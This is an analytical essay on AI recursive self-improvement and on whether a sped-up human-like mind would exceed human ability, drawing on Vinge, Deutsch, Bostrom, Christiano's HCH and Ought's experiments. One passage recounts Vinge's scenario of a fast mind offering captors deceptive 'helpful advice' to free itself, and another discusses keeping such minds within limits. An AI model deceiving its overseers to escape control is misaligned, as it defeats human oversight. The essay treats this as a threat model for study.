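In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up progress but leaves R unchanged, so fast progress doesn't prove that AI is driving its own improvement. The length of a development cycle also limits how fast improvements can compound. If R is 1.5 and each cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however much research happens in between.

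Acceleration can also end by itself. In one version of the model, σ equals 2/(1 − x), where x is the share of the available progress that researchers have already made. If χa stays at 3, R starts at 1.5 but drops below 1 once a third of the progress is complete. A new approach to AI could then make more progress possible. Laboratories that learn from each other can also cross the threshold together. If each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 from its own work and gets another 0.4 from the other's, their combined R is 1.1.

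In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute, and they try to estimate where AI research stands now. They show that a machine able to design better machines wouldn't necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines improve at finding them. The statistician I. J. Good had claimed in 1965 that such a machine would certainly cause one.

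In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- The return to research compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so this number is about 1.
- The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5. This means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.
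- The effect of capability on research is how much one more point on that index raises research productivity. Nobody has measured this well.

The third number would have to be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive. As a rough comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high, and conclude that current feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

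With the 9% figure, the three numbers multiply to about 0.56. By the simple model's arithmetic, a loop of that strength would still multiply the effect of other improvements by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. But progress would slow down if the other improvements stopped.

The rate may also have risen recently, which the average wouldn't show. If all of the fourfold increase had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the rate over those eight would be 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't make that calculation, but they say the effect is probably increasing.

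A second method in the paper suggests a weaker loop. Older estimates suggest that one more index point is worth roughly as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. The effect on all research is that figure multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI models. Even at 30%, the share would have to be about half to reach the threshold. Companies don't publish the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. It may be rising fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

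Two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on the assumptions. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of research in other fields makes growth infinite within six years. The simulation describes a hypothetical economy, so it doesn't contradict the finding that today's feedback is too weak.

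Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to speed up some parts of research much more than others. If software already runs at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency, AI can make it at most twice as fast. If training a model has two equally expensive steps and AI makes one nearly free, the total cost falls by only about half, and progress stalls until AI can improve the other step too. They think a near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow, easily checked tasks such as software, games and mathematics than in AI's abilities as a whole.

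## What follows for a human-like mind run at higher speed?

Language models may also tell us something about a different kind of machine, one that thinks the way a person does but much faster. It could be an emulation of someone's brain, or a program that closely copies how people reason. Nobody has built such a mind, so the case for what it could do rests partly on an analogy:

1. Language models learned to reason from people.
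2. When the same model gets more time to think, it solves problems it otherwise couldn't, including some that no person had solved.
3. A sped-up human-like mind would resemble such a model in the ways that matter.
4. Speed alone would therefore take a human-like mind beyond human level.

A human-like mind run at higher speed would exceed human level almost by definition if both were given the same amount of time. It is harder to say whether it would reach results that people never would, or only reach sooner the results that people would eventually reach.

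### How far the analogy holds

Models learned to reason from many people. Abreu and colleagues point out that a language model learns to mimic a whole group, with many different abilities and biases. A fast copy of one mathematician would instead start with that person's knowledge and blind spots.

More time clearly helps some fixed models. But the models that solved open problems also had reward training, so they are poor examples of what a model trained only on human writing can do with extra time.

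Experiments closer to pure imitation offer only modest support. Extra thinking gave s1-32B a small gain, and nobody tested whether adding search made the chess imitators stronger than the people they imitated. In Abreu and colleagues' artificial world, extra thinking let a model outperform all its demonstrators, but only on two-step questions.

Models are also better than a sped-up person in some ways and worse in others. They have read far more than anyone, but people gained more from extra time on METR's research tasks than the models of 2024 did. Someone who spends a year on a problem also learns new skills along the way, while a model's weights usually stay the same however long it thinks.

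A fast copy of a leading mathematician might well have produced the flood of results that Gowers found missing in August 2026. So the models of that summer may have been too weak to stand in for a sped-up person, and the argument's conclusion could be true even if the analogy is bad.

We can't learn from individual people what a human-like mind would do with more than a working lifetime to spend on a problem. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years has 80,000 hours, and a mind running 10,000 times as fast would use up that much time in eight hours.

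### A fast dog and a universal mind

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that speed was the most important difference. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a mind equivalent to a person's but faster "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than greater speed. To suggest how large the difference between the two might be, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

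Hardly anyone expects the dog to succeed, but that doesn't prove that people have a similar limit. Vinge added that a cleverly rewired dog mind might do better at high speed. His example leaves open whether human minds are already wired well enough.

Vinge also doubted that a merely fast mind would be easy to control. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. He guessed that such a mind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but at that speed three weeks is more than 57,000 years of thinking.

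The physicist David Deutsch argues in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch* that human minds have no limit like a dog's. In his view, a brain can run any program a computer can, given enough time and memory, so its hardware is limited only in speed and memory, and technology can add to both. Even if an ability such as mathematical insight depended on a special brain region, that region would have to work by computing something, so an artificial device could compute the same thing and send the same signals to the rest of the brain.

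In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch also rejects the idea that some ideas are too hard for people to understand even with unlimited hardware. He argues that if a better computer can't fix the problem, then saying that people can't understand some part of reality amounts to saying that it has no explanation. He compares this to believing in the supernatural. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces the relevant passages.

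Deutsch agrees with Vinge about the dog. He tells Patel that a wolf finding its way through an unfamiliar forest follows a very sophisticated program in its genes, without creativity. Running that program faster wouldn't make it creative. But he guesses that an ape could have a human intellect if someone changed its brain, neuron by neuron, to hold the right program, an idea close to Vinge's rewired dog. Deutsch thinks there is only one great jump and that people have already made it, while Vinge expected at least one more.

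Patel objected that more than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level on a literacy survey, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, brain damage aside, such differences come from culture and from what people want to learn. Patel then cited the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families, which correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that an unidentified trait might lead different parents to treat both twins alike, which is possible, but he gave no evidence for it. Inherited differences in ability are the simpler explanation, and they would suggest that people with much the same brain design can differ a lot in what they achieve in a given time.

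Commenters in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* object that computing something isn't the same as understanding it. One says that with endless time and paper he could probably work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, without really understanding the result. Another says that his kindergarten self could have carried out the steps of Boolean logic without any idea what they were for. Deutsch's book also distinguishes the two. But his argument from computer science supports only the claim that people can compute anything, and he offers as a guess the further claim that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer like a person.

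Even if Deutsch is right, his claim covers what a mind can reach in principle, not how long it will take. He acknowledges that some versions of the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. A fast mind might therefore understand any theory once someone explained it, but still take millions of years to discover it alone.

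Bostrom's position lies between these two. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes him as saying that fast minds, better minds and large organized groups of minds differ in "direct reach" because each suits different tasks. But each could eventually create the others, so they have the same "indirect reach". A fast human-like mind might fail at a problem and then design a better mind that solves it. Any limit on the quality of its own thinking would then protect people only until it had built that better mind.

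*Superintelligence 5* also argues that a fast mind can do nearly anything a comparable group can. If so, the enormous growth in the number of scientists is relevant evidence. One commenter estimates that from 1800 to 2000, the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000, about as much as the number of scientists rose, so total output would have hardly changed. His estimate is weak evidence because he based it on four lists of advances and hadn't published the analysis.

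The reason for the decline would matter more than its exact size. The commenter blames the way science is organized, because researchers can read and follow up only a tiny share of one another's work. A single fast mind would mostly avoid that problem. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who worked on graphene, said the experiments had gone from fairly simple to extremely difficult within a few years. A fast mind would run into the same difficulty sooner.

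### Building long thoughts out of short ones

Instead of one person who thinks for a very long time, Paul Christiano imagines a huge number of copies who each think briefly. In Christiano (2018), *Humans Consulting HCH*, a man named Hugh can put questions to a machine, which answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". A real version would replace the perfect copies with a prediction program, P:

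HCHᴾ = P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ.

One reader objected that if every Hugh passes the question along, nobody does any work, and that otherwise the machine only speeds up an answer Hugh would have reached alone. Another replied that the copies could divide the work. For example, Hugh might see that three smaller results would prove a conjecture and ask for each separately. Copies would break these down further until they reached steps that someone could prove directly. The objection is still a fair description of HCH, which lets Hugh do much more thinking of the same kind.

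A commenter asked what HCH could do with ten levels if each person had one day and ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could also pass along pointers to information. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. But no one in it thinks for more than a day, and the commenter replied that a day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus. A single fast mind could spend as long as it needed learning calculus.

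Christiano also doubted that the version based on prediction would be as capable as the program inside it, but he thought a version trained to give the answers a person rates most highly would probably match it. He wrote this years before reasoning models, but the same question has come up with them, because imitation alone may leave some of a model's ability unused.

Ought, a research nonprofit, tested whether people can solve a problem by taking short turns at it. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes the experiment, in which 103 programmers volunteered in late 2018 to work on mathematical programming problems. Each player had ten minutes on a problem, then handed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the problem. They solved four of the 40 problems they started, in 48 hours of total work.

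That is an average of 72 minutes per problem, and one player alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90. So the relay probably wasted a lot of time. The work was unevenly spread, though, and only 25 problems had more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans also warn that the players were inexperienced and might have become better at dividing up the work. They add that nobody ran a careful comparison with people working alone.

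The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on one problem. A one-line mistake in the code was still there at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. A former player recalls opening ten-page documents that took the whole turn to read. He made the most progress when someone had left a clear task that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

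Ought later switched from having people split up tasks to having them split up the checking of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any interesting task had to be divided into an extremely large tree of smaller ones. The checking trees also grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments for more than two months without settling the original question.

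In a simpler test, Ought (2020) had experts make true or false claims about film reviews and support them with arguments. Each judge saw only one step of an argument and never the whole review. With the claim alone, the combined judgments were right for 55% of 49 claims, about the same as guessing. Adding quotations raised this to 65%, and adding intermediate claims raised it to 69%. The last gain was two claims, and the researchers chose the scoring settings after seeing the results.

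Some mistakes happened because the evidence was spread across the whole review. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations referred to the characters as "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the full review could tell that the characters were immature adults, but no short quotation made this clear.

These experiments are discouraging for HCH, but they don't show that dividing up long thought is impossible. AI agents also work in a kind of relay when they continue from summaries of what they did earlier, and newer models make progress that way. The experiments provide even less evidence about a fast mind that remembers its own work.

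### Which gains would carry over?

Some of the ways in which models improve with more computation would also work for a fast human-like mind.

| Source of improvement | Would it carry over? | What the mind would need |
|---|---|---|
| Trying again | Yes | Attempts that differ from one another |
| Voting | Yes | Copies, or fresh starts, that don't share the same mistake |
| Notes and long calculations | Yes | Paper or a computer |
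| Outside checking | Yes | A check that is fast and reliable |
| Reward training | Partly | The ability to learn from a huge amount of practice |
| Very wide knowledge | Partly | A much better memory than a person's |
| Non-human forms of reasoning | No | A mind that isn't human-like |

People already use notes and outside checks, and a mathematician can run the same proof checker as a model. Retries are less straightforward because a person remembers the last attempt, which helps with learning but can lead them to repeat the same approach. A program can restart from the same state each time, so it can make independent attempts and vote among them.

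The time needed to check results also limits how much speed helps. If a project consists of a year of thinking and a year of waiting for experiments, a mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast still needs slightly more than a year, so it finishes only about twice as fast. This is one reason to expect the largest gains in mathematics and software, where a computer can do the checking.

Speed could replace some of what models get from reward training. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 440 working years for that much practice, but a mind running 10,000 times as fast would need less than four days. That mind would have to keep learning throughout. An emulated brain might do so, but a program that only predicts what a person would say, using fixed weights, would not. And someone with 440 years of practice at hard problems might no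 longer think much like an ordinary person.

Reading is similar. The models in the Erdős benchmark could search 476,000 mathematics papers. At two hours of its own time per paper, the fast mind could read them all in four days, but with a normal human memory it would forget most of them. It could look things up again, but if a proof depends on noticing that two obscure papers fit together, it helps to have both in mind at once. This may be the models' greatest advantage over one fast person.

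There is less reason to think a human-like mind would lose much by giving up non-human reasoning. In DeepSeek's small test, for example, keeping a model to one language barely reduced its scores. But nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether their newest models rely more on reasoning that people wouldn't use.

### When more attempts are enough

Suppose that solving a problem takes a lucky idea. Each attempt takes a person an hour and has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and a program can check the answer instantly. A person who made 80,000 attempts over a career would have about an 8% chance of solving it. Even if it thinks no better than a person, the mind that runs 10,000 times as fast could make 1.68 million attempts in a week, which gives it an 81% chance. After 30 days it would be almost certain to succeed.

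If the problem requires a concept that this mind never produces, the chance of success per attempt, p, is zero. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is then also zero for any k, so a million years of thinking would achieve no more than an hour would. Vinge's dog would presumably never work out calculus for this reason, however fast its mind ran.

It is hard to tell these two problems apart from failed attempts alone. After n failures in a row, we can be about 95% confident only that p is below 3/n. Ten thousand failures therefore suggest that p is below 0.03%, so it could be zero or one in a million. A language model's p is never exactly zero, but it can be so small that no computer could ever make enough attempts to expect a success.

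A mind can also reach many new concepts in steps. Suppose a concept depends on three ideas, each of which comes up once in 1,000 attempts. A mind that needs all three in the same attempt will succeed about once in a billion attempts. If it can recognize each idea as useful and keep it, it will need only about 3,000 attempts. Mathematics has grown in roughly this way, and general relativity could build on existing calculus. Working in steps requires the mind to recognize a promising idea when it has one. A dog might not, even if the right idea occurred to it, and Gowers thinks models may lack this judgment too.

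A very fast mind would also need an unusually good checker. If one attempt in a million is correct and the checker passes only one wrong answer in 100,000, about 91% of the answers it accepts will still be wrong. Running faster would help the mind find a correct proof sooner, but the checker would still accept about ten wrong proofs for every correct one.

### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

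One way to compare the views is to give a single mind more and more time on problems too hard for it. Vinge's example suggests that progress will eventually stop and that only a redesigned mind will get further. Deutsch's view suggests that a mind able to create explanations will never be permanently stuck if it has enough memory. The Erdős results seem to fit Vinge's view better, because Astra reliably solved two problems that the other models never solved. However, those models had too few attempts to show a real limit on what they could solve.

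These results can't count for or against Deutsch, because he might not accept that the models are the right kind of mind. According to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, his book says that chatbots could get much better at imitating people without getting closer to true AI. His view more clearly predicts that people can come to understand anything a machine discovers. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof could become a test of that prediction, though it is far too soon to judge. If graduate students are studying the proof's ideas in ten years, it was not beyond human understanding. Deutsch's claim will look much weaker if machines are building on those ideas and no person can explain them, even with a computer's help.

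To test Bostrom's idea of indirect reach, researchers could compare the problems a model solves in a long run with those solved by a successor it trains using the same amount of computation. If the successor solves problems that the original never does, a limit on the original's thinking offers little safety.

If HCH works as predicted, many short thinkers who pass each other notes can match one long thinker, and adding levels to the tree keeps improving the result. The AISI team's study compared ten short runs with one long run, but it doesn't test this prediction because the short runs couldn't communicate. A fairer test would let the short runs exchange notes and give both setups the same total number of tokens.

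Conjecture's 2023 proposal for cognitive emulation depends on a different prediction, that developers who understand how a system reasons can keep its abilities within a human range. They should then be able to forecast what it will achieve with 100 times as much thinking time. If such a system regularly surprised them on long runs, copying human reasoning would not be enough to limit it. They would also have to limit its running time and the number of copies, much as Trazzi and Yampolskiy proposed limiting a machine's hardware.

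The most direct test of the whole argument would be to train a large model only on human writing, without reward training, and then give it a proof checker and steadily more inference-time compute. Researchers could see whether it solves problems that none of the people it learned from could solve, and compare it with an otherwise identical model that had reward training and the same inference-time compute. The training text would have to exclude reasoning written by other models, which is already difficult, as DeepSeek found with its own pretraining data.
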